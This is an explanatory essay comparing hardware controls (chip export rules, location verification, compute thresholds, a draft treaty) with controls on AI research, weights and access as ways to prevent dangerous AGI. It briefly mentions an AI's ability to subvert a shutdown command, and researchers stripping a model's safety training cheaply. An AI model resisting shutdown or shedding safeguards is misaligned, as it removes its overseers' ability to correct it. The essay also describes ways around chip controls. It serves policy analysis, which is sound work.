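# Restricting AI Hardware or Restricting AI Software: Two Ways to Limit Dangerous AGI Development

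## What AI models need, and the two places to restrict them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that is substantially better than people at all cognitive tasks. Some researchers expect that such systems could do harm on a very large scale. The survey *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists human disempowerment and even extinction among the possible results of mismanaging AI. A government that wants to stop anyone from building dangerous AI can restrict the hardware, meaning the specialised chips that AI needs, or the software, meaning the research, the trained models and the programs that people may run. What each kind of restriction can achieve depends on how AI models are made and what it takes to run them.

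### Training, weights and inference

Most current AI models are neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions whose result depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Training is the computation that finds good values for the parameters. The computer runs a stretch of text through the network, compares the prediction with the actual next token, calculates what small change to each parameter would have improved the prediction, and makes those changes. It repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

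The values at the end of this process are the model's weights, which are stored in an ordinary data file. After the first long run on general text, called pretraining, developers usually train the model further on chosen examples or on graded attempts at tasks, which changes the weights again. Inference is running the finished model. The computer takes in text, performs the multiplications with the weights held fixed, and produces one token, then repeats the cycle until the answer is complete.

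Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and most of the multiplications do not depend on one another. An AI chip, such as NVIDIA's H100, is faster than an ordinary processor because it does many more of them at once. But any computer simply carries out one instruction after another, and nothing in that process distinguishes a multiplication in an AI model from one in a spreadsheet. An ordinary computer will therefore run any program that fits in its memory, including an AI model, though perhaps very slowly. NVIDIA also markets the H100 for genome sequencing and scientific computing. A machine that runs everything except forbidden AI would need an extra mechanism that current designs do not include by default.

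### The cost of making a model and the cost of running it

Compute is the field's word for computing power and for the hardware that supplies it. The unit for measuring a training run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Two estimates cover most of what a policymaker needs, and both go back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They apply to a dense model, one in which every parameter takes part in the processing of every token. Each parameter then accounts for one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives

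inference FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens.

Training costs more because the computer must also work backwards through the network. At each layer it calculates how the error depends on that layer's weights, and also how it depends on the layer's inputs, so that it can pass the correction further back. Each of these calculations costs about as much as the forward run. The backward pass therefore adds 4 FLOP per parameter to the original 2:

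training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues left out the computation needed to relate each token to the ones before it, because it is small when the model is large and the text is short. The omission matters more for very long texts. The training formula is still commonly used, and *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) calls it "the common approximation". For a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, the formula gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI give the same figure, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports.

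Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* gives two training-compute thresholds above which legal duties apply, and this model falls between them. A model above 10²³ FLOP is presumed to be general-purpose, and a model above 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to carry systemic risk.

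The H100's datasheet from NVIDIA (2024) lists a speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training, but that figure assumes a shortcut for networks in which many weights are zero. Without the shortcut, the maximum is half that, about 989 trillion. Real training runs are well below even this speed because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. When Meta's engineers trained the largest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), they got 380 to 430 trillion FLOP per second out of each H100, or 38 to 43% of the maximum. At 40% utilisation, one H100 would need 1.6 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 500 years, to complete the example. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which trained much smaller models on 128 H100s, reached 56% utilisation, and at that rate the example would still take about 360 years.

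The example is close to Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in April 2024 with 70 billion parameters and trained on a little over 15 trillion tokens. Meta's model card records 6.4 million H100-hours of pretraining, or about 730 years on a single chip, so the textbook estimate is, if anything, too low. Companies shorten the training time by using thousands of chips together. On 16,000 H100s, the number Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model, 6.4 million chip-hours would take about seventeen days. The chips alone would draw up to 11 megawatts.

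Running the model is another matter. Each token costs 2 × 70 billion, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP, and the model would have to process 45 trillion tokens before its inference had used as much compute as its training. An answer of a thousand tokens amounts to about a third of a second of arithmetic on the same H100. (In practice it takes longer, perhaps ten seconds for a single user, because the chip has to read all the weights from its memory for every token.)

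The file is small as well. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights take up 140 GB. Users can round them to fewer bits with some loss of quality. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* lists a later Llama model of the same size that was released at 16 bits and can run at 8 or 4. At 4 bits per parameter, the file is about 35 GB. That fits in the 80 GB of memory on one H100 or in the main memory of a well-equipped desktop computer, though the desktop would produce text far more slowly. It also fits on a memory stick, even though training the model took five centuries of chip time.

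Newer models show the same gap. Beam, from the American company Reflection, is a mixture-of-experts model with 501.3 billion parameters, of which only 23.4 billion are active for any one token. The formulas use only the active parameters, but the size of the file depends on all of them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 23.8 trillion pretraining tokens, which implies roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half the figure for the 70-billion-parameter example, yet Beam's weights need some 250 GB at 4 bits. Reflection then trained the model further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever succeeded. That stage alone occupied 10,500 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips for four weeks. A 4-bit copy of the resulting model runs on four chips, which would have needed about 200 years to do the reinforcement learning. In Reflection's tests,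 the four chips served 64 sessions at once at about 51 tokens per second each.

Beam also shows the limits of the simple formulas. The training estimate covers only pretraining, so it excludes those four weeks. Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) points out that the inference estimate omits prompt processing and the overhead of serving users. Both formulas give the right order of magnitude, which is enough to compare making a model with running one, because the two differ by many orders of magnitude.

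Changing a finished model falls in between. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that this later training typically needs much less compute than pretraining. That still holds for small adaptations. *LLMQ* (2025), a paper on training with consumer hardware, describes adapting a 7-billion-parameter model to school mathematics problems in about half an hour on one gaming card. But it no longer always holds, since Beam's reinforcement learning used more chip-hours than all of Llama 3 70B's pretraining, and on newer chips.

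Making a capable model takes industrial-scale computing, and so does running one for the public, but copying a model or running it privately does not have to. Sastry and colleagues note that most AI compute goes to inference, or running trained models, because popular services answer so many requests. They cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference makes up 90% of its AI work. A private user who wants only one copy does not need that scale. The online essay *Is it possible to prevent AGI?* invites readers to run small language models at home, on almost any computer from the past decade with 4 GiB of memory. Its author concedes that cheaper machines could not train such a model and that a better one would take something like a decade. Published estimates disagree widely on whether anything that fits on a home computer could amount to AGI.

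### The two routes

A hardware restriction is a rule on who may make, buy, hold or use chips, and how many. The United States has had one since October 2022, when it banned selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI. A software restriction is a rule on which AI research, models or programs people may develop, publish, obtain or run. A government could aim such a rule at any of four quite different targets.

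It could restrict research and its publication, by forbidding certain lines of work or keeping papers and code out of circulation. The aim would be to hold back knowledge of how to get more capability from the same hardware. A single paper can add a lot to that knowledge. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, greatly increased what developers could get from a given amount of compute, and Sastry and colleagues observe that its inventors used about as much data and compute as earlier researchers already had.

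A rule might forbid developers to release a model's weights, or allow it only on conditions. A model is called open-weight if anyone may download and run its weights. Meta's own conditions for Llama 3 require users to provide contact details, avoid using the model for weapons work, and delete their copies if Meta ends the licence after a breach. These are contract terms, so someone who ignores them can still run a downloaded copy.

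Access to hosted models is a third target. A hosted model runs only on servers that its provider controls, and customers use it over the internet. The provider can therefore check who a customer is, refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model. This makes rules on access comparatively easy to apply, as long as the weights remain secret.

Finally, a government could restrict what people run on computers they own. It could do so by law and inspection. It could also require an on-chip control, which is a mechanism in the chip that reports, limits or authorises what the chip does. The software rule would then depend on hardware to enforce it.

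### A chip and a file

A chip is a physical object. While one party is using its full capacity, nobody else can use it, and whoever holds it can switch it off or disconnect it. Many people can use copies of the same file at once, and no single holder can switch them all off. Sastry and colleagues call computing hardware a rivalrous good, unlike data, algorithms and trained models, which people can share at almost no cost and still keep. If the police seize a thousand chips, those chips are out of use, but if they delete a thousand copies of a model and miss one, its owner can replace the rest within hours.

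The difference between restricting chips and restricting files is smaller before a file leaks. Sastry and colleagues rate the ease of excluding people as high for compute, medium for data and trained models, and low for algorithms. A company can keep a model's weights on guarded servers for years, although a hacker or an employee may steal them. A restriction on files has to prevent every leak, while a restriction on chips can still work despite some smuggling if dangerous AI requires many chips.

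People hold roughly four positions on restricting AI. Some would restrict the hardware, since chips are physical, easy to count and made in very few factories. Others would restrict research, models and access, because the danger comes from what the chips run and most computing is harmless. A third group would combine the two approaches by building chips that run only approved programs. A fourth would restrict neither, because they fear surveillance and concentrated power or expect both approaches to fail. These groups disagree about how much hardware dangerous AI needs, whether anyone can tell what a computer is running, how people would evade each restriction, and whether a government could undo a breach.

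Many people combine the two approaches. Sastry and colleagues argue for governing chips, but also expect any serious regime to include rules on the use of models. In a summary of the same work, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues add that "some things are better ungoverned". *Is it possible to prevent AGI?* argues that prevention would require limits on both computers and research, and that success is close to impossible. Its author considers hardware hard to restrict and information harder.

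## The case for restricting hardware

People who favor restricting hardware usually argue that it is difficult to restrict anything else. Once someone has made a dangerous model, enforcing rules on its use depends on finding every copy. Harm can also spread without the model, as when someone uses it to design a pathogen and the design reaches people who never had access to the model. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on use are necessary but too weak against the worst risks, and that governments must also be able to act while a developer is still making the model, which means controlling what the developer needs. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent, since it covers the precursors of chemical weapons as well as the weapons.

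A developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Sastry and colleagues consider compute the easiest of these to govern because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated.

### Four properties of AI chips

Large AI clusters are easy to detect because they need so much electricity in one place. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon's cloud business announced in 2023. NVIDIA's eight-chip server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts before counting networking, storage and cooling. Such a site can cover several football fields, cost billions of dollars and require a long process to obtain permits and power. They cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023, though there are surely more now.

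A small cluster is harder to spot. Sixteen H100s fit in two of those servers and draw about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as two home chargers for electric cars. A builder could also hide a large site underground or inside another industrial plant, though in 2024 Sastry and colleagues knew of no underground AI supercomputer. Satellite images also do not show whether a building holds AI chips or the general-purpose servers that fill most large data centres.

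Hardware is excludable because whoever holds a chip can cut off other users, such as a customer who rents it or a hacker who has broken in. Nobody can do this with published information. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. But only a chip's current holder has this power. With current designs, neither the manufacturer that sold the chip nor the government that let it leave the country can switch it off.

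Chips are also easy to quantify, because they come in whole numbers and have published speeds. An inspector who knows how many chips a site has, and how long it has had them, can work out the largest training run the site could have completed. No such calculation works for researchers, since citation counts are a poor guide to what a person can invent. Sastry and colleagues also accept that civil liberties rightly limit how far a state may monitor or direct people.

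Finally, supply depends on very few companies. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC relies on those machines. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts TSMC's share of the world's advanced semiconductors at over 90% as of 2023. Sastry and colleagues estimate that the chip designer NVIDIA has over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, the type of processor that includes the H100. That figure excludes the AI chips Google designs for its own data centres. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory stacked beside the processor, and nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

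The market-share figures for TSMC and NVIDIA are several years old and may have changed. American legislators evidently still see the same companies as the points of control, because the bills now before Congress target NVIDIA, ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron. New competitors would take a long time to emerge, since extreme ultraviolet lithography took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Some analysts think older methods could make high-end chips, but they expect a considerable loss of efficiency.

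Advocates also point to how rare these chips are. Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022 high-end AI chips made up less than 1% of all advanced chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so a rule covering only those chips would leave almost all of the world's computing unaffected. They compare such a rule to the control of nuclear material, which governments have managed more or less successfully for decades by tracking a scarce input. They admit that the comparison is loose, because a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, and enriched uranium has far fewer uses than a capable model.

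### The limits that advocates concede

All four properties describe the present industry, and Sastry and colleagues expect some of them to weaken. Each year a given capability takes fewer operations and a dollar buys more of them, and developers may learn to spread one training run over many smaller sites. They reply that the most capable models will still need the most compute, so hardware rules will continue to cover the leading developers. This helps much more if the danger lies in being ahead of everyone else than if it begins at a fixed level of capability, which cheaper hardware will eventually reach.

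Some dangerous models may never need much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 needed, and a similar model trained for harmful biology could need equally little. Altering a finished model can take even less compute. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200, and say that compute governance cannot reliably reach systems this small.

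They also expect evasion by smuggling, by renting and by using larger numbers of weaker chips. Over a longer period, a country cut off from chips has a strong reason to build its own supply chain, and if it succeeds, the countries restricting chips lose their leverage. Controls that work can also do harm. A regulator's records of who is training what would attract spies, and central control over compute could help a government or a large company entrench itself. The authors therefore want rules that exempt consumer hardware and small-scale computing, apply only to harms too large for later penalties to remedy, and are reviewed at least once a year.

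### Export controls

Export controls are the most developed hardware restriction in use. Concentrated supply gives a government the power to withhold chips, but it may prefer to sell them. In the United States, the Commerce Department decides which chips need a licence and who gets one, and it can loosen these rules as freely as it tightens them. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let NVIDIA sell the H200, a successor to the H100, to approved Chinese customers. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the department had approved nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. None had shipped by then, and NVIDIA says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

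The AI OVERWATCH Act is partly a response to this discretion. It would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to the export rules, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. It would also ban selling China and other countries of concern chips at the level of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which came after the H200. The journalist Maggie Eastland reports that the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a revised text that would make the ban on the most advanced chips permanent.

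The MATCH Act would extend restrictions further up the supply chain, to the machines that make chips. US officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, and the administration would then impose US controls on foreign toolmakers. An earlier version of the bill would have barred companies like ASML from servicing certain machines that Chinese customers already own. The current version would allow this with US permission. Controls on chipmaking machines matter because a ban on selling chips works only while the buyer cannot make its own.

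Neither bill was law in early December 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach both, along with the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill. Eastland notes that Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century, so all three measures are likely to become law, though Congress still has to vote.

### Knowing where the chips are

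A chip can end up somewhere its export licence doesn't allow. Sastry and colleagues describe one remedy, an international registry in which manufacturers, sellers and resellers would record every transfer of an AI chip. Auditors could then find out who last held a missing chip. Each chip would need an identity that nobody could forge. This could come from a physically unclonable function, which uses tiny manufacturing variations as a fingerprint. A secret factory for unregistered chips is unlikely for the same reason that supply is concentrated.

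A registry still relies on people to report honestly. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would add a check on the chip itself. According to Eastland, the Commerce Department would have to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS.

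Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* lists several ways to locate a chip: satellite positioning, signals exchanged with a tracking site, and geofencing, which limits what a chip can do outside set boundaries. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found methods based on signal delay the most promising. In these methods, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message. The chip answers with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server measures how long the answer took.

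No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Suppose a landmark in Kuala Lumpur sends a request to a chip and gets an answer in 5 milliseconds. The signal travelled at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 750 kilometres. The Chinese mainland is about 2,000 kilometres away, and an answer from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. A cheat can delay an answer but cannot speed it up, so a fast answer proves that the chip is near, provided that nobody has extracted its secret key and put it in another device. A slow answer may only mean that the network was busy.

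Eastland reports that NVIDIA and other companies in an industry group objected that chip tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. NVIDIA has also campaigned against "backdoors", "kill switches" and "spyware" in its chips. Supporters of the Chip Security Act dispute these objections. Researchers have demonstrated the delay method on H100s. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, a former Intel firmware engineer argues that the chips already contain the necessary communication hardware, so NVIDIA would only need to issue a firmware update. The article also cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes a clause against interpreting the bill to require a kill switch or geofencing. The group adds that on-site audits could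 cover data centres with no internet connection.

The bill has support on both sides of American politics. Dorsey (2026) argued for it at the conservative Heritage Foundation in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren also backs it.

NVIDIA has since weakened its own objection that tracking chips is infeasible. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool with which customers can show US auditors the identity and location of their chips. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips.

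It is much less certain that Fleet Intelligence works against a customer who wants to cheat. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that it relies on a program the customer installs on its servers. The program runs on the H100's generation of chips and the two later generations, but only the later two can add cryptographic proof that the hardware is genuine. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that NVIDIA has not said when the requirement begins or what happens to a company that refuses. It also relays an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that signal timing can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring data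 centres it is in. Voltgrid News also relays a warning that a well-resourced adversary could make a chip appear to be somewhere permitted.

### Rented chips

A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia and train a model on them without importing anything. Location checks do not help, because the chips are where they should be. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over this kind of rental. The House passed it in January 2026, but it then stalled in the Senate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. The department issued an interim rule on remote access in mid-November without waiting for the bill, and NVIDIA says that it is applying the rule worldwide and would welcome a law to support it. The AI OVERWATCH Act also contains provisions on remote access, so Congress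 may resolve the issue even if the separate bill goes no further.

Rules on renting chips depend on cloud companies knowing their customers. Sastry and colleagues propose that providers verify the identity of anyone who buys a large amount of AI compute and report heavy use to a regulator. Providers already have most of the information, since they bill by the chip-hour and know how they have linked the chips together. A few companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, own most of the data centres outside China that can train large models, so a government would have few firms to supervise. Ordinary customers would notice no change. Rules on cloud providers don't cover developers that own their chips, so those developers must report their own use.

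### Compute thresholds

A reporting duty needs a definition of "large". Laws usually define it by a compute threshold, an amount of training FLOP above which a duty or a ban applies. A threshold is convenient because developers can tell in advance, from the size of the model and its training data, whether a planned run will cross it, whereas they can test what a model can do only once it exists.

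The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to decide which models need closer attention. The developer of a model above the threshold must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer may argue that the model does not carry systemic risk despite its size. The threshold does not ban any models, and the Act does not limit who may hold chips or how many.

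Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, set its main threshold for reporting AI models at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. The threshold was 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because smaller models of that kind might help to design weapons. The order also required companies to report any computing cluster with a capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at their maximum 16-bit speed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

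A high compute threshold exempts nearly everyone. Sastry and colleagues wrote that 10²⁶ FLOP would cost at least $100 million to rent, beyond the reach of any university laboratory or start-up. That figure is too low, because at the 2023 price and the utilisation they assume ($5.60 per H100-hour and 30%), the cost is about $520 million. On the same assumptions, 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $5 million and 10²² about $52,000. Lowering the threshold by a few powers of ten therefore changes the kind of organisation the law covers. Regulators also have to keep adjusting the threshold, because the capability achievable with a given amount of compute changes over time.

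### A treaty built on chip counts

The most complete plan for restricting hardware comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing models. They want it to cover every country because they think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months if the United States paused alone.

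Articles IV to VII deal with training and chips. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. A tighter cap of 10²³ applies to post-training, which is further training of a model that already exists. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s has to move to a site that the coalition monitors. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and inspections, while the coalition would track new chips from the factory onwards. (The draft also restricts research.)

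These limits are far below current practice. They would have made it illegal to train Llama 3 70B, which took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or to pretrain Reflection's Beam. The cap on post-training matters because developers can now do so much with a model after pretraining. Beam's reinforcement learning ran on 10,500 chips for four weeks. Even if each chip had averaged only a tenth of an H100's maximum speed, that stage would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 25 times the cap.

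Scher and colleagues argue that the limits should be low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and setting the limits too high could be catastrophic. They also expect better algorithms and data to make a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP considerably more capable by the time a treaty took effect. The parties could change the limits later.

The figure of 16 chips makes more sense when converted to computing speed. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, 16 H100s deliver 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and 10,000 deliver 4 × 10¹⁸.

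| Size of training run | 16 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 18 days | 42 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP | 6 months | 7 hours |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 years | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 50 years | 1 month |

Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could pass the 10²² FLOP threshold in less than three weeks, and the coalition might never know, so the cap on clusters does little to enforce that threshold. The cap does protect the ban at 10²⁴, because a secret run on those chips would take five years with 16-bit numbers, which is too slow to be competitive. But an H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which Scher and colleagues assume when they estimate the cost of training, and that would cut the time to two and a half years. If ten people with 16 chips each managed to train together over the internet, they could reach 10²⁴ in six months with 16-bit numbers, or three months with 8-bit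 numbers.

This margin requires regulating far more training runs than Sastry and colleagues recommend. A university department can afford a run of 10²² FLOP, and would need the coalition's approval to exceed it. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their plan does not exist. They accept that it would mean forgoing useful AI, imposing costs on industry, risking leaks of sensitive information and giving up the American lead. They consider these drawbacks preferable to a race that they think carries at least a 10% chance of extinction, but a reader who puts the chance far lower has little reason to accept the same trade-off.

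### What a permitted chip may still do

Hardware rules can limit how many AI chips someone can have, where the chips are kept, and who holds them. A government can refuse a licence for 10,000 chips, check that chips it licensed for Malaysia are still there, and find out which company owns them. A group that cannot obtain more than a few dozen chips will not be able to train a frontier model with present methods.

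The same rules do very little to show what a permitted chip is computing. The owner of 10,000 licensed H100s could run weather simulations all year except for one long weekend, when they complete a training run that the MIRI draft forbids. An inspector who checked only that the chips were in place would not detect the violation. Scher and colleagues recognise the problem, and the coalition they propose would monitor what the chips are doing as well as where they are, starting with whether they are training a new model or running an existing one.

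## The case for restricting models, research and access

People who would restrict software argue that the danger lies in particular models and in the methods for making more capable ones, since a chip does no harm until someone runs something dangerous on it. They think the law should target those models and methods, not chips, which would let weather forecasters, film studios and hospitals keep buying as much hardware as they want. A software rule can also cover models that already exist. Meta finished training Llama 3 70B in 2024, and limiting chip sales now cannot undo that training, but a rule on who may host or use the model could apply immediately.

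Some of these people add that chip controls have disappointed. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that Chinese developers are closer to the frontier after three years of American restrictions than they were before. They cite OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models had under 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and roughly 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. But those figures reflect price as well as capability, and nobody knows how close the Chinese companies would be if they had been free to buy any chip.

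*You Can’t Export-Control the Future*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, an American research centre, compares AI to malware rather than uranium, because AI is hard to contain, easy to adapt and most dangerous where people use it. It concludes that the effective controls are at the points where people reach a model: cloud services, identity systems, monitoring tools and application programming interfaces (APIs), through which a customer's software sends requests to a hosted model. Banks fight fraud in much the same way, by checking who is opening an account and watching for odd payments rather than trying to stop criminals from owning computers.

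This argument is about misuse. The Center cares less about whether rivals can ever obtain compute than about defending against what people do with AI, and it wants open-source defensive tools to spread. Controls on customers don't stop a company from building a superintelligence on its own servers, and they don't affect anyone who runs a downloaded model at home without an account or API. To address those cases, a government has to act earlier, by restricting research or the release of weights.

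### Research

A limit on chips gets weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s working with 8-bit numbers need about two years to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. If somebody finds a way to get the same capability from a tenth of the compute, the same chips need only about ten weeks, without their owner breaking any rule on hardware. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty therefore includes a research ban as well as chip limits. They point out that current models need far more data to learn than a person does, which suggests that much more efficient methods remain to be found.

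Article VIII of the draft restricts better methods for training general-purpose AI if they would significantly raise its capability towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute it needs. It also restricts methods for spreading training across unmonitored sites or evading the compute thresholds. The remaining restrictions cover new ways to manufacture AI chips, and more efficient chip designs, which would make a data centre easier to hide. Research on particular applications, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, stays legal. The restrictions also cover approaches other than neural networks, such as AI modelled on the brain, because one of them might catch up.

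The treaty's technical body would sort restricted research into two classes. Researchers could do "controlled" work under monitoring, but "banned" work would be illegal, as would funding, teaching or publishing it. The body could move the boundary as the field changed, and would have to do so often, because the boundary depends heavily on how it interprets "significantly" and "dramatically". A chemist who gets a drug-discovery model to learn from less data may have found a method that works just as well for general-purpose AI. The draft calls for each country to set up a secure channel for reporting such accidental discoveries.

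Article IX relies on people to monitor research because satellites cannot detect ideas. Each country would have an agency that knows the researchers working near the forbidden areas, tells them what is forbidden and punishes those who break the rules. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted work, and the researcher's own government could oversee the interview. The officials would also track where these people now work and place auditors inside a few high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories.

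Scher and colleagues think there may be few enough leading researchers for restrictions on research to work. The published contributor lists for six leading models, three of them Chinese, contain 2,708 names in total. Allowing for companies that publish no such list, they estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. A government could interview 5,000 people, but too many others might have a good idea for it to interview them all. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge.

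It would also need informants. Article X protects people who report a secret project from dismissal and prosecution, voids any non-disclosure agreement that would silence them, and offers them and their families asylum. A credible report can lead to a challenge inspection, in which the host country has 24 hours to let inspectors in. But the council that runs the treaty must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own laboratories. The draft partly makes up for this by leaving both countries free to run their own intelligence operations.

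Scher and colleagues cite the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a legal precedent. It made all data on the manufacture of atomic weapons secret unless a government commission decided that publication would do no harm. This rule is known as the "born secret" doctrine because it applies even to a bomb design that a private physicist works out without access to government files. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the doctrine is compatible with free speech.

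The nuclear comparison makes a research ban look easier than it would be. In 1946 most of the people who knew how to build a bomb had worked on a single government project, and they still needed uranium or plutonium. Scher and colleagues concede that private companies already hold much of the knowledge they want to restrict. They also cite American controls that treated encryption as a munition until 1996, but that precedent doesn't help them much, since the attempt to restrict the RSA algorithm failed.

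Other precedents rely less on punishment. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed to voluntary guidelines that ruled out certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. From 1994, the International Science and Technology Center kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs so that they would have less reason to sell what they knew. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments begin with publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. This seems a reasonable place to start, because a field whose members cannot publish, raise money or hire will progress much more slowly, even if a few carry on in secret.

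The draft's commentary admits that intelligence agencies would probably notice a large project but might miss a handful of researchers working on ordinary computers. Interviews also work only on human researchers. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to do much to advance superintelligence themselves. That judgement is now more than a year old, and they expected monitoring to become harder as models improved.

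On 3 September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders announced his Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to propose outlawing superintelligence. Sanders also wants a pause on advanced AI development. According to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, anyone who violated or tried to get around these rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, a sentence similar to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains would require them to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

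A new federal agency would monitor frontier models throughout their development and use. It would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence.

Penalties like these should deter companies and salaried researchers, who have a lot to lose and whose colleagues could report them. A prosecutor could use chip records to show that a company had trained a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. It would be harder to prove that the company had built a superintelligence, or was trying to, because that would require evidence of what the model could do or what its developers intended. The agency could destroy a superintelligence only if it found every copy.

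### Releasing and hosting weights

Publishing a model's weights is a single act by a known developer, and nobody can reverse it. A licensing rule would require the developer to submit the model to a regulator for testing first, and the weights would stay private unless the model passed. The regulator would also have to test the model with its safety training removed, since users can remove that training cheaply.

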